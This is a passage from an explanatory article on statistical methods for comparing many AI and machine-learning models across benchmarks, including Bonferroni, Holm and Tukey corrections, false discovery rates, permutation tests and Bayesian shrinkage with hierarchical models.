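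Lazic argues that such choices are mostly convention. Researchers can weaken the correction by splitting their tests into many small sets or by leaving out non-significant comparisons, and readers can rarely tell whether this has happened. *StrictPRMBench* (2026), which compares ways of combining the scores that reward models give to individual reasoning steps, is unusually open about its choices. It applies Holm's correction within separate sets of 14 tests and labels one of these sets a sensitivity analysis that was designed during verification and not independently preregistered.

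A reasonable rule is to match the set of comparisons being corrected to the paper's claim. If a paper claims that a model is better on one named benchmark, correcting within that benchmark is enough. If it claims that the model is better "on several benchmarks" and the researchers chose those benchmarks based on the results, the set should include every benchmark they tried.

### One error variance for all the models

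Much of the trouble with five datasets comes from estimating the variance of each difference between two models from only five numbers. Repeated-measures ANOVA instead estimates a single variance from the whole table of scores. It treats each score as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the dataset and random noise. It then subtracts the first three and estimates the variance of the noise from what remains across all the models.

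With k models and N datasets, this estimate has (k−1)(N−1) degrees of freedom, which are roughly the number of independent pieces of information about the noise. Ten models on five datasets give 36, compared with 4 for a single pair. Tukey's test then divides each difference between two models by a shared standard error, and compares the result with a critical value based on the widest gap expected among k equal models. These are the critical values for ten models and five datasets:

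| Tests | Separate variance for each pair | One shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| All 45 pairs | 8.4 (Bonferroni) | 3.4 (Tukey) |
| Nine tests against a control | 5.4 (Bonferroni) | 2.8 (Dunnett) |

Nearly all of the gain comes from sharing the variance. Bonferroni's correction with the shared variance would give about 3.5 for all 45 pairs, almost as low as Tukey's 3.4.

The effect on power is large. Suppose ten models have normally distributed scores, and two of them differ on average by one standard deviation of their score difference. The table compares the chance of detecting that difference under the two methods.

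| Datasets (N) | Separate t-tests with Bonferroni's correction | Tukey's test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 15% |
| 10 | 17% | 47% |
| 20 | 72% | 89% |

These figures depend on ANOVA's assumption that differences have the same variance for every pair of models, called sphericity. Demšar warns that violations do even more harm in the pairwise tests than in ANOVA's overall test. Two versions of the same model will usually differ by similar amounts on every dataset, while two unrelated models may each win by a wide margin on different datasets. A shared variance is then too large for the first pair and too small for the second. If the differences between two equally good models had twice the shared standard deviation, Tukey's test with ten models and five datasets would find a false difference in that pair alone about 10% of the time.

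In the C4.5 example, the variance is about three times as large for some pairs as for others. Tukey's test would find a significant difference between the plain version and the version with both settings tuned, but separate t-tests with Holm's correction do not. We should be cautious about this result because it arises partly from Tukey's test using a shared variance that is smaller than that pair's own variance.

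ANOVA can go wrong for other reasons too. When Otero and colleagues simulated equally good search engines, ANOVA with Tukey's test produced very high error rates with 50 topics and few systems. Unequal variances between pairs probably don't explain this, because all the systems in each simulation came from the same curves. Mandujano Reyes writes that Tukey's guarantee is exact only when every model has a score on every item and the errors are independent with equal variance. If researchers need an exact guarantee for data with gaps or clusters, he recommends Holm's or Bonferroni's correction.

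### Shuffling the scores

Permutation tests replace the assumed normal curve with shuffled versions of the actual scores. The statisticians Peter Westfall and Stanley Young popularized the idea of using the most extreme result in each shuffled table to correct for multiple comparisons. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels* (2023) describes a version for search engines, which works like this when applied to models and datasets:

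1. Within each dataset, shuffle the scores among the models at random.
2. Calculate each model's new average, and record the gap between the highest and the lowest.
3. Repeat this many times. Otero and colleagues used 100,000 shuffles.
4. For each pair of models, count how often the recorded gap is at least as large as the pair's real gap. This share is the pair's p-value, already corrected for all the pairs.

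The shuffled tables contain the same overlap between pairs as the real one, so researchers don't need a formula for it. They also get around the smallest p-value of the Wilcoxon and sign tests, because each dataset can now be shuffled in k! ways instead of two. Suppose one model comes first on every dataset and another comes last. A shuffled table can match their gap only if one model gets the best score every time and another gets the worst. Any two models can do this on the first dataset, but the same two must do it again on each of the others, with probability 1/(k(k−1)) each time. The p-value is therefore

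(k(k−1))^(1−N).

For two models, this is the familiar 2^(1−N). For ten models on five datasets, it is about 0.000000015, and even two datasets give 0.011.

Two datasets can be enough because this test, like the Nemenyi test, assumes that all ten models are interchangeable. That was true of the equal systems that Otero and colleagues simulated, so the test matched the intended error rate there. If some models really differ, the guarantee can fail for the others. For example, the test can find a difference too often between two equal models that take turns at the top and bottom while the rest stay in between.

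Usually, though, the test is too strict. Shuffling mixes the scores of good and bad models, so real differences between models count as noise. If the models' true scores vary as much as the noise does, the gap needed for significance rises by about 40%. Otero and colleagues found that the test had virtually no power to detect every difference among five or ten systems. This mixing is a better explanation for their result than the large number of shuffles, which they partly blame. A p-value is a share of the shuffles, so doing more of them doesn't make it larger.

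Researchers can avoid this assumption by reversing signs instead of shuffling. For each dataset, they either keep the signs of all the differences between models or reverse them all. This gives 2^N patterns for N datasets, and they record the widest average gap between any two models in each pattern. A pair's corrected p-value is the share of patterns whose widest gap is at least as large as the pair's real gap. The method is valid even if some models differ, provided the differences between equal models are jointly symmetric around zero. The smallest corrected p-value is 2^(1−N), so six datasets can be enough for any number of models, whereas Bonferroni's correction needs eleven for ten models. But with six datasets, a pair is significant only if no pattern other than the original and its complete reversal produces as wide a gap between any two models.

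### Allowing a share of false claims

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the second with 2α/m, and so on up to the largest, which is compared with α.
3. Find the last p-value in the order that is at or below its threshold.
4. Claim that difference and every difference with a smaller p-value.

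The procedure's thresholds rise much faster than Holm's, so on the 55 pairs in *GameEngineBench* it would find at least 36 significant differences instead of 27, including all three of Fable 5's disputed leads. At a 5% false discovery rate, we would expect at most about two of the 36 to be false.

With few datasets, one clear win is still not enough. The smallest possible Wilcoxon p-value with eight datasets is 0.00781. Ten models form 45 pairs, so the seventh Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 7 × 0.05/45, or 0.00778, just below that p-value, and the eighth is 0.00889. The procedure therefore finds either no differences or at least eight. Eight pairs with the smallest p-value are enough. If fewer pairs reach it, the procedure requires more pairs with slightly higher p-values, such as 15 pairs at or below 0.0156, the next possible value. The table shows the fewest pairs that can be enough for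 ten models, both for this procedure and for Hochberg's, which aims to limit the family-wise error rate.

| Datasets (N) | Smallest p-value | Pairs needed, Benjamini–Hochberg | Pairs needed, Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | impossible | impossible |
| 6 | 0.0313 | 29 | 45 |
| 7 | 0.0156 | 15 | 43 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 8 | 40 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 4 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 2 | 21 |
| 11 | 0.0010 | 1 | 1 |

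All eight wins could come from one excellent model that beats eight of its nine rivals on every dataset, or from a few very weak models that lose to all the others. This is a weakness of the procedure, because adding very weak baselines produces easy wins, which can loosen the threshold for the close comparison that readers care about.

Otero and colleagues recommend Wilcoxon tests with this procedure. Its error rate was almost exactly 5% in their simulations of equal systems with 50 topics, and it had the most power of the corrected tests when the simulated systems differed. It also did best with real search engines, but 590 of the 595 pairs in that experiment truly differed by their criterion. That left almost no opportunity for false claims, so a procedure that yields more claims was bound to look better.

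The usual guarantee for comparing all pairs also requires plenty of data. A stricter version of the procedure, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, keeps its guarantee under any dependence between the tests. It divides every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or about 4.4 for 45 pairs. With eight datasets, the smallest number of pairs that could be declared significant together would then rise from eight to 31.

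The choice of error rate can decide a paper's conclusion. *ProactBench* (2026) tests 36 correlations between benchmarks, using the scores of 16 models. In one group of six correlations, three remain significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and none under Holm's. The paper reports both results and advises caution about that group. Lazic worries that researchers will switch to the false discovery rate only after the stricter correction has found nothing. Demšar considers the false discovery rate less suitable for comparing learning algorithms because researchers must decide what rate is acceptable, but they must make the same decision for a family-wise error rate. The choice should depend on the consequences of a false claim. A few mistakes may be fine in a long list of candidates for further testing, but a false claim about which model is best is more serious.

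### Treating questions as the sample

Researchers can get far more data by treating each question, instead of each dataset, as one observation. Mandujano Reyes did this in his comparison on MMLU-Pro, where the 1,497 questions covered all 14 subjects. The six models have about 7 billion parameters each, and their accuracies were close:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 29.1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.8% |
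| Yi-6B-Chat | 27.1% |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 25.5% |
| Yi-6B | 25.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 23.8% |

The standard error of a difference was about 1.3 percentage points. Tested on its own, a pair needs a gap of about 2.5 points to be significant, and five of the 15 pairs have one. Bonferroni's correction raises the required gap to about 3.8 points, which only three pairs reach. Holm's correction gives the same three. With so many questions, correcting for 15 comparisons raises the required gap by only about half.

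One of the three, Mistral-7B-v0.1 against Yi-6B, is still doubtful. Mandujano Reyes also fitted a mixed-effects model, which treats the difficulty of subjects and questions as random, and the p-value for this comparison was then 0.0034, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0033. His first version of the model allowed for subjects but not for individual questions. Its standard error was 1.57 points instead of 1.30, so it lost most of the benefit of giving every model the same questions.

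Kotawala works out how many questions a comparison needs. If two models have accuracies p_A and p_B, and their correct answers have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference on one question is

σ² = p_A(1−p_A) + p_B(1−p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1−p_A)p_B(1−p_B)).

Reaching 80% power requires 7.85 × σ²/(p_A−p_B)² questions, which is 1,028 for accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. If the two models answered different questions, each would need about 1,470. Correcting for all pairs of ten models would raise the 1,028 to about 2,200. Kotawala also warns against a common shortcut. Some power calculators report the number needed for two separate groups, and researchers may multiply it by 1−ρ to allow for shared questions. With three of the five formulas and programs he checked, this gives 515, only half the correct number.

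He applied the formula to five language models on four benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, giving ten model pairs per benchmark and 40 in all. A pair is "unresolved" if the benchmark is too small to detect the gap between the two models with 80% power.

| Gap in accuracy | Pairs | Unresolved without correction | Unresolved with Bonferroni's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
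| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| Over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Correction changes the result for only three of the 40 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the top ten are unresolved, with or without correction for those nine comparisons. Correcting for all 45 pairs in the top ten would leave five neighbouring pairs unresolved, because distinguishing the fifth-placed model from the sixth would then require about 12,400 questions instead of 5,786, and the benchmark has 12,032.

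These results support claims about new questions of the same kind as those in the benchmark. They don't show that a model would also lead on a new task. To see why, compare what happens when Kotawala allows the gap between two models to vary by subject. The required number of questions is then larger by a factor of

1 + (questions per subject − 1) × r,

where r is the correlation between the gaps on two questions from the same subject. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject, so even a correlation of 0.036 raises the requirement more than thirtyfold. Six of the nine neighbouring pairs are now unresolved instead of four. The result also depends on how researchers group the questions. When Kotawala grouped them by difficulty, all nine pairs were unresolved.

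Mandujano Reyes's mixed-effects model doesn't include this kind of variation. It lets some subjects be harder than others, but only by the same amount for every language model, so the subject effect cancels in a comparison of two language models. His three significant differences therefore apply to new questions with the same mix of subjects. For claims about new subjects, the sample size would be closer to 14 than to 1,497, and for claims about new benchmarks, MMLU-Pro is a sample of one.

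### The case against correcting at all

Some researchers would rather not correct p-values. Lazic argues mainly that nobody knows how many tests to correct for, because researchers try several analyses, look for patterns before choosing a test, and reuse data that other groups have already searched. He compares correcting for an unknown number of tests to solving y = 12/x without knowing x. His argument applies well to public benchmarks, where many teams test models on the same questions and publish only some of the results.

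Correction also reduces power, and the loss grows with the number of models. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, who also oppose correction, propose a table with a cell for each pair of models. Each cell contains three statistics, including an uncorrected Wilcoxon p-value, and none of them changes when researchers add other models. They want readers to pay more attention to the size of the differences than to significance. But by default their software prints cells with p-values below 0.05 in bold, which encourages readers to treat those differences as established.

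Ferro and Sanderson (2024), in *Uncontextualized significance considered dangerous*, reach the opposite conclusion for search engines and call corrections "critical for experimental work". According to Otero and colleagues, their results suggest that 40% to 50% of uncorrected significance tests in that field are likely to be false positives. The share will vary between sets of models because it depends on how many of them really differ.

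When the total number of tests is unknown, correcting only for the reported ones is too lenient, but not correcting at all is even more lenient. Lazic's argument is a better reason to fix the set of tests in advance and publish every uncorrected p-value, so that readers can apply a different correction, than to skip correction. *GameEngineBench* lists both corrected and uncorrected p-values for all 55 pairs.

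Lazic also mentions a check that Thomas Steinfatt suggested in 1979, which is to divide the number of false claims expected by chance by the number of significant results. For the six models on MMLU-Pro, 15 tests at the 0.05 level would produce 0.75 false claims on average if all the models were equal. Five pairs were significant before correction, so the ratio is 15%. This gives a rough idea of how far to trust the significant results as a whole, but it doesn't identify which claims are false. Lazic prefers to leave the p-values alone and correct the estimated differences by shrinkage, because a false claim starts with an overestimated difference.

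## How does shrinkage deal with many comparisons?

The model at the top of a leaderboard is usually a good model that also had some luck, so its score is probably higher than it would be on new datasets. The model at the bottom was probably unlucky. Shrinkage allows for this by moving every score towards the average of all the models. This narrows the gaps between models, so fewer of them look like real differences.

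Shrinkage moves the models' scores toward their average, and it should move them further when more of their spread is due to luck. Nearly all of the spread is luck when ten models are almost equally good, and very little is when they range from terrible to excellent. A hierarchical model estimates how much the models really differ, and shrinks the scores less when they differ more.

### Prior and posterior

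Bayesian statisticians use a probability distribution to describe what they know about an unknown quantity. The prior is this distribution before they see the data, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards. To get the posterior, they multiply the prior probability of each possible value by the probability of the observed data if that value were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1.

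Here the unknown quantities are the models' true scores, meaning the averages they would get over all datasets of the same kind. The normal hierarchical model makes two assumptions about them:

1. The true scores, θ, are draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the between-model spread. This is the prior.
2. A model's observed average, y, is its true score plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation s. This is the standard error of the average, after researchers remove the differences in difficulty between datasets.

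The posterior for one model's true score is then proportional to

exp(−(θ−μ)²/(2τ²)) × exp(−(y−θ)²/(2s²)).

The two exponents add up to a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also a normal distribution. Its mean is the value of θ where the exponent peaks, which is where (y−θ)/s² = (θ−μ)/τ². Solving for θ gives

posterior mean = μ + B(y − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Each score keeps a share B of its distance from the common mean. This share is 20% when τ is half of s, 50% when they are equal, and 90% when τ is three times s. The posterior standard deviation is s√B, which is smaller than s because the other models' scores provide some information about each model.

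These formulas treat μ and τ as known. In practice, researchers estimate both from the same scores, and τ is hard to estimate well when there are few models.

### An example with ten models

Suppose ten models have an average score of 70 points, with s = 2 and τ = 2. Then B is one half, so every score moves halfway to 70.

| Model | Observed score | Score after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75.0 | 72.5 |
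| B | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| C | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| D | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| E | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| F | 69.6 | 69.8 |
| G | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| H | 67.8 | 68.9 |
| I | 67.0 | 68.5 |
| J | 65.6 | 67.8 |

(These scores are invented, but they fit the assumptions. Their variance is about 8, which is what we would expect from adding τ² and s².)

To compare two models, we need the posterior of the difference between them. The common mean cancels, so the posterior mean of the difference is B times the observed difference. Its variance is the sum of the two models' posterior variances, or 2Bs². A z-score is a difference divided by its standard deviation, so for models 1 and 2

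posterior z = B(y₁ − y₂) / (s√(2B)) = √B × (y₁ − y₂)/(s√2).

The last fraction is the classical z-score, the one researchers would use without shrinkage. Since √B equals 1/√(1 + s²/τ²), this means that

posterior z = classical z × 1/√(1 + s²/τ²).

The multiplier is always below 1, so shrinkage reduces the significance of any difference between two models. In the example, every difference halves, but its standard deviation falls only from 2.83 to 2.00.

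Shrinkage moves the estimates closer together. Gelman and colleagues contrast this with the usual corrections, which widen the intervals around the estimates without moving them. The table shows 95% intervals for three of the differences, in points.

| Pair | No correction | Bonferroni's correction for 45 pairs | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and J | 3.9 to 14.9 | 0.2 to 18.6 | 0.8 to 8.6 |
| A and I | 2.5 to 13.5 | −1.2 to 17.2 | 0.1 to 7.9 |
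| B and J | 1.7 to 12.7 | −2.0 to 16.4 | −0.3 to 7.5 |

Researchers who claim a difference whenever the interval excludes zero would claim seven differences without a correction, one with Bonferroni's correction and two with shrinkage. The shrinkage intervals are less than half as wide as Bonferroni's. Bonferroni's interval for A and J includes a lead of 18 points, which is hardly believable when the true scores have a standard deviation of 2.

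Bonferroni's correction also doesn't correct exaggerated differences. When τ = s, the true difference between two models is on average half the observed one, however large the observed one is. A stricter threshold reduces the number of claims, but those that remain are still exaggerated by a factor of two. This is why Lazic compares adjusting p-values to treating the symptoms of a disease. In one of his simulations, five of 100 genes differed between two groups. Shrinkage moved most of the estimates to zero and left four genes distinct, but hid one real difference.

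### When is shrinkage stricter than Bonferroni's correction?

For a posterior z-score of 1.96, two models need a classical z-score of

1.96 × √(1 + s²/τ²).

| Between-model spread | Classical z needed with shrinkage | Classical z needed with Bonferroni's correction for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| τ = s/2 | 4.38 | 3.26 |
| τ = s | 2.77 | 3.26 |
| τ = 3s | 2.07 | 3.26 |

With shrinkage, the required z-score depends on how much the models differ relative to the noise. The number of models doesn't appear in the formula, so a hundred models with the same τ and s would need the same z-scores as ten, while Bonferroni's critical value would rise to 4.42.

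Shrinkage and Bonferroni's correction are equally strict when 1.96 × √(1 + s²/τ²) = 3.26, which gives τ ≈ 0.75s. Shrinkage is stricter when τ is smaller than that. The standard deviation of the observed scores is then less than about 1.25s, so most of their variance is noise. With more models, Bonferroni's correction becomes stricter, so the two methods are equally strict at a smaller τ.

| Models (k) | Bonferroni's critical value | Crossover |
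|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.81 | τ = 0.98s |
| 10 | 3.26 | τ = 0.75s |
| 20 | 3.65 | τ = 0.64s |
| 100 | 4.42 | τ = 0.50s |

Shrinkage is therefore not a general way to regain the power that corrections take away. With few datasets, s is large, and this is when shrinkage is strictest. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, and s is 2 points with five datasets. Two models then need a classical z-score of 4.38. With twenty datasets, s falls to 1 point and the required z-score to 2.77. It would take 180 datasets to bring it down to 2.07. (These figures assume that researchers know s. If they use a separate t-test for each pair on five datasets, Bonferroni's critical value is 8.4, not 3.26.)

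The next table shows how often each method would produce a claim when comparing two of ten models, and how many of those claims would favour the worse model. It assumes that the hierarchical model is correct and that researchers know τ and s.

| Between-model spread | No correction | Bonferroni's correction | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = s/2 | 8% of pairs, 14% of claims wrong | 0.35% of pairs, 6% of claims wrong | 0.01% of pairs, 2% of claims wrong |
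| τ = s | 17% of pairs, 4% of claims wrong | 2% of pairs, 0.5% of claims wrong | 5% of pairs, 1% of claims wrong |
| τ = 3s | 54% of pairs, 0.5% of claims wrong | 30% of pairs, 0.01% of claims wrong | 51% of pairs, 0.4% of claims wrong |

When the models are very different, shrinkage yields nearly as many claims as no correction, and few of them are wrong. It yields almost no claims when the models are similar.

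Gelman (2016), in *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem*, simulated a million comparisons for each of the two smaller spreads, using a cut-off of 2 instead of 1.96. With τ = s/2, 73,774 comparisons were significant in the classical analysis and 62 were significant after shrinkage. With τ = s, the significant classical estimates averaged 2.64 standard errors, while their true values averaged 1.34. After shrinkage, the significant estimates averaged 1.68 and their true values 1.69, so selecting significant results no longer exaggerated the effects. Gelman stresses that this works only if the prior is right.

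### Why the number of comparisons drops out

Shrinkage doesn't need a correction for the number of pairs because it limits the share of claims that are wrong. If a 95% posterior interval lies entirely above zero, the posterior probability that the true difference is below zero is at most 2.5%. Since this limit applies to every claim, the average probability of error across all claims is also at most 2.5%, however many there are.

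*Recent developments towards optimality in multiple hypothesis testing* describes a theorem by Charles Lewis and Dorothy Thayer with a similar conclusion. They considered all pairwise differences among normally distributed true means, and assigned a loss of 1 to a claim in the wrong direction and a loss of α to making no claim. The rule that minimizes expected loss then keeps the expected share of claims that are in the wrong direction at or below α.

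This guarantee is more like controlling the false discovery rate than the family-wise error rate. The share of errors stays small, but their number grows with the number of claims. With a hundred models and τ = 3s, shrinkage would yield about 2,500 claims among the 4,950 pairs, and we would expect about nine of them to favour the worse model. Bonferroni's correction would yield about 800 claims, almost certainly with no such errors. Researchers who need every claim to be right therefore still have reason to use a correction.

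Applied researchers also agree about this less than Gelman's title suggests. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) is an overview of methods for experiments that compare versions of a product. It concludes that a prior estimated from at least 200 past experiments only partly replaces a correction when researchers test several metrics at once, because some of the increase in false positives remains.

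### Eight schools

Gelman and colleagues tested their approach on a dataset that the statistician Donald Rubin analyzed in 1981. Eight schools had each run an experiment on coaching for the SAT, an American college admission test. The schools correspond to models here, and each school's score is the number of points that coaching added.

The estimated effects ranged from −3 to 28 points, but their standard errors were between 9 and 18 points, so most of this spread could be due to chance. After shrinkage, the estimates ranged from 5 to 11. School C moved from below school E (−3 against −1) to above it (6 against 5) because its standard error was larger (16 points against 9), so its estimate moved further towards the mean. Lazic notes that corrections never change the order of the p-values, while shrinkage can change the order of the estimates. The order stays the same if all the models have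 the same standard error, as in the ten-model example. But a leading model with scores on only a few of the datasets could fall behind one with scores on all of them.

Gelman and colleagues then simulated new experiments with the same standard errors. In each of 1,000 runs, they drew eight true effects from a normal distribution, added noise and compared all 28 pairs of schools. They made the comparisons once using separate estimates with no correction, and once using a hierarchical model that estimated μ and τ from the simulated data.

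| Standard deviation of true effects | Method | Significant comparisons | Share with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Separate estimates | 7% | 63% |
| 5 points | Hierarchical model | 0.5% | 89% |
| 10 points | Separate estimates | 12% | 86% |
| 10 points | Hierarchical model | 3% | 96% |

With the smaller effects, 47% of the runs produced at least one significant difference between separate estimates, compared with 5% under the hierarchical model.

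With the larger effects, across 28,000 comparisons in 1,000 runs, shrinkage reduced the number of significant differences with the wrong sign from about 470 to 34, but it also reduced the number with the right sign from about 2,900 to 800. Gelman and colleagues describe this loss as a tradeoff for more reliable comparisons.

The simulation didn't include Bonferroni's correction, but we can roughly calculate its results. With a standard deviation of 5 points, about 0.4% of the comparisons would have been significant, almost the same as with the hierarchical model. With 10 points, about 1.6% would have been significant, half as many as with the hierarchical model.

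Under the stated assumptions, about 80% of the significant differences between separate estimates should have the right sign when the standard deviation is 5 points, and over 90% when it is 10. The published shares from the simulation are lower, at 63% and 86%, and it is unclear why. Shrinkage would still lead to fewer and more reliable claims, but its advantage in reliability may be smaller than the table suggests.

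### US states and infant health

Gelman and colleagues also compared the average mathematics scores of fourth-grade pupils in every pair of US states. The official report on these tests uses a correction that limits the false discovery rate. Gelman and colleagues instead fitted a hierarchical model to the 2007 scores, drew 1,000 sets of true scores from the posterior, and claimed that one state was better than another if it was ahead in at least 950 of them. This produced more claims than the official method did. They conclude that the official method corrects too much when the true differences are large.

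Part of the gain comes from the cut-off, however. Requiring one state to be ahead in 95% of the draws is a one-sided rule, equivalent to a posterior z-score of 1.645. The usual two-sided rule requires 97.5%, or a z-score of 1.96. If the states differ so much that there is almost no shrinkage, the one-sided rule is more lenient than an ordinary uncorrected test. The official correction isn't very strict in that situation either. If four-fifths of the pairs were significant, for example, the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold would be 0.04, or a z-score of 2.05. If both methods used the same two-sided cut-off, most of the difference between them might disappear.

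The contrast with Bonferroni's correction would be much larger, because it would require a z-score of about 4.1 for fifty states, however much the states differ. Gelman and colleagues object that classical procedures widen the intervals as the number of comparisons grows, even when the data clearly show that the states differ.

Another of their examples is a programme for premature and underweight babies at eight sites. The programme had a significant effect at seven sites without a correction and at five with Bonferroni's correction. When they analyzed the results by birth weight, some of Bonferroni's intervals included zero, but none of the hierarchical model's intervals came close to it. Shrinkage helped here because it moved each site's estimated effect towards an average well above zero. This advantage doesn't apply to comparisons between models, because the difference between two models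 always shrinks towards zero. Shrinkage could help researchers who want to know whether each of several models beats chance.

### Can two models be exactly equal?

Gelman and colleagues also have a more basic objection to corrections. The family-wise error rate counts claims of a difference between things that are exactly equal, and they doubt that such things exist outside fields like genetics. The statistician John Tukey made the same point in 1991, writing that the effects of A and B "are always different" (quoted in Replication Index's *Tukey 1991 explains Null-Hypothesis Testing in 8 Paragraphs*). Two language models with different weights will answer some questions differently, so their average scores over all possible datasets would almost certainly differ in some decimal place.

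If no two models are equal, a claim that two models differ can't be false, but it can get the direction wrong by saying that A is better than B when B is better. Gelman and Tuerlinckx (2000), in *Type S error rates for classical and Bayesian single and multiple comparison procedures*, call this a Type S error (S for sign). They found that up to 50% of significant classical results can have the wrong sign when the true differences are tiny compared with the noise, because chance then decides which model comes out ahead. For claims based on 95% posterior intervals, the rate was between 0 and 2.5%.

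Critics reply that ordinary tests already limit sign errors. Replication Index's *Gelman’s Type-S Error* (2026) points out that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level is two one-sided tests at 0.025, one for each direction. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that ruling out a difference of exactly zero changes nothing, because a single point on a continuous scale has zero probability.

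This reply is correct, and it applies to Bonferroni's correction too. If A is slightly better than B, a test at level α/m will favour B with probability at most α/(2m). Over all m pairs, the chance of even one sign error is therefore at most α/2, or 2.5% when α is 5%. So the correction is still useful even if no two models are equal.

But the chance of making any sign error can be much lower than the share of claims that have the wrong sign. With ten models and τ = s/2, Bonferroni's correction yields an average of only 0.16 claims across all 45 pairs. Because there are so few claims, the chance of any sign error is below 1%, but about 6% of the claims have the wrong sign. A researcher planning a study may be satisfied with the low overall chance, but someone reading about a published difference would want to know about the 6%.

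Replication Index adds that sign errors almost disappear once power reaches 50%, so the solution is to collect enough data. That isn't always possible with few datasets, but sign errors are rare even at much lower power. If the true difference is one standard error, an uncorrected test has only 17% power, and about 1% of its significant results have the wrong sign. If the true difference is half a standard error, about 9% of them do. Sign errors are therefore mainly a problem for models that are nearly equal.

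### Near-equality among variants of one model

AI developers often compare models that are nearly equal, and sometimes ones that are exactly equal. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so chance easily explains the gap.

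Models being compared are rarely identical, but they are often nearly so. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, developers typically finish with several variants of a new model that perform about equally well overall, and Meta privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Models also change slightly throughout training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined the last 30 versions of a small language model saved during training, and found that their accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points. Some of the 435 pairs among those versions may differ only in the sixth decimal place, and claiming that one version in such a pair is better would be useless even if it were correct.

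Gelman and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that assuming near-equality doesn't justify corrections either, since the data on US states clearly rule it out. That is a good answer for the states, but not for 30 versions of one model. They also accept that a correction makes sense when differences are known to be tiny. Their example is a study which found that attractive parents have more daughters. Real differences in sex ratio are usually below one percentage point. Gelman and colleagues counted 20 comparisons that the researcher could have made, which gives a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. The reported p-value of 0.015 is well above that.

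Gelman has since become more worried about such hidden comparisons. *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014), a post on the blog Error Statistics, quotes him as saying that, despite the title of his paper, "now I spend lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons". In his reply to Lakens, he writes that corrections can be important but that the problem comes up less often with hierarchical models.

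Shrinkage can also help when some true values are exactly equal. *Rapid and Scalable Bayesian AB Testing* (Chennu, Maher and colleagues, 2023) simulated experiments at Apple that compared 16 versions of a message in each of 16 settings, which makes 1,920 pairs. Some versions had exactly the same true response rate. The hierarchical model, without a correction, produced fewer false positives among these than separate estimates did. It took longer to start finding real differences when there was little data, but it missed fewer of them in the end.

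If all the compared models are variants of one model, τ is small and shrinkage will rarely yield any claims of a difference. A leaderboard that mixes a few variants with very different models is harder to handle, because τ is then large and the small differences between the variants hardly shrink.

Another option is to test against a minimum effect instead of zero, which means claiming a difference only if the data show that it is large enough to matter. *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors*, a paper by Lakens and others, recommends this approach, and researchers can also use it with a posterior. Suppose that differences of less than 1 point don't matter in the ten-model example. The posterior probability that A is more than 1 point better than I is 93%, and for A and J it is 96.8%. Both fall short of 97.5%, so researchers would claim neither of the two differences that shrinkage found.

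## What happened when hierarchical models were used to compare machine-learning models?

Some researchers have used hierarchical models to compare one pair of machine-learning models, pooling the pair's differences across datasets. Others have compared many models together and pooled across the models. Only the second approach brings the models' scores closer together, so only it can replace a correction for the number of pairs.

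### Pooling one pair's differences across datasets

Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling*, developed a hierarchical t-test for comparing two classifiers. It uses results from cross-validation, in which researchers split a dataset into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Ten rounds of cross-validation with ten parts give 100 measured differences in accuracy per dataset. These differences are correlated because the training sets overlap. The t-test assumes a correlation of 0.1, which makes the 100 differences about as informative as eight independent ones.

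The hierarchical model has three levels:

1. On dataset i, the measured differences scatter around a true difference δᵢ. Each dataset has its own amount of scatter.
2. The true differences are draws from a Student distribution with centre δ₀ and scale σ₀. This is a bell curve whose tails can be heavier than the normal curve's, so a few datasets can be exceptional without distorting the rest.
3. The centre, the scale and the heaviness of the tails have broad priors, and all the datasets together determine their values.

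Shrinkage here moves the difference on each dataset towards the pair's average difference. Corani and colleagues prove that this makes the estimates more accurate. Write x̄ᵢ for the average measured difference on dataset i, σₙ² for the variance of its error, and σ₀² for the variance of the true differences. The shrunken estimate is wx̄ᵢ + (1−w)δ₀, and its error is

w(x̄ᵢ − δᵢ) + (1−w)(δ₀ − δᵢ).

The two parts are uncorrelated and average zero, so the mean squared error is w²σₙ² + (1−w)²σ₀². With w = σ₀²/(σ₀² + σₙ²), this simplifies to wσₙ². Since w is below 1, this is always smaller than σₙ², the error without shrinkage. The proof doesn't require the true differences to be normally distributed, but it assumes that δ₀ and both variances are known.

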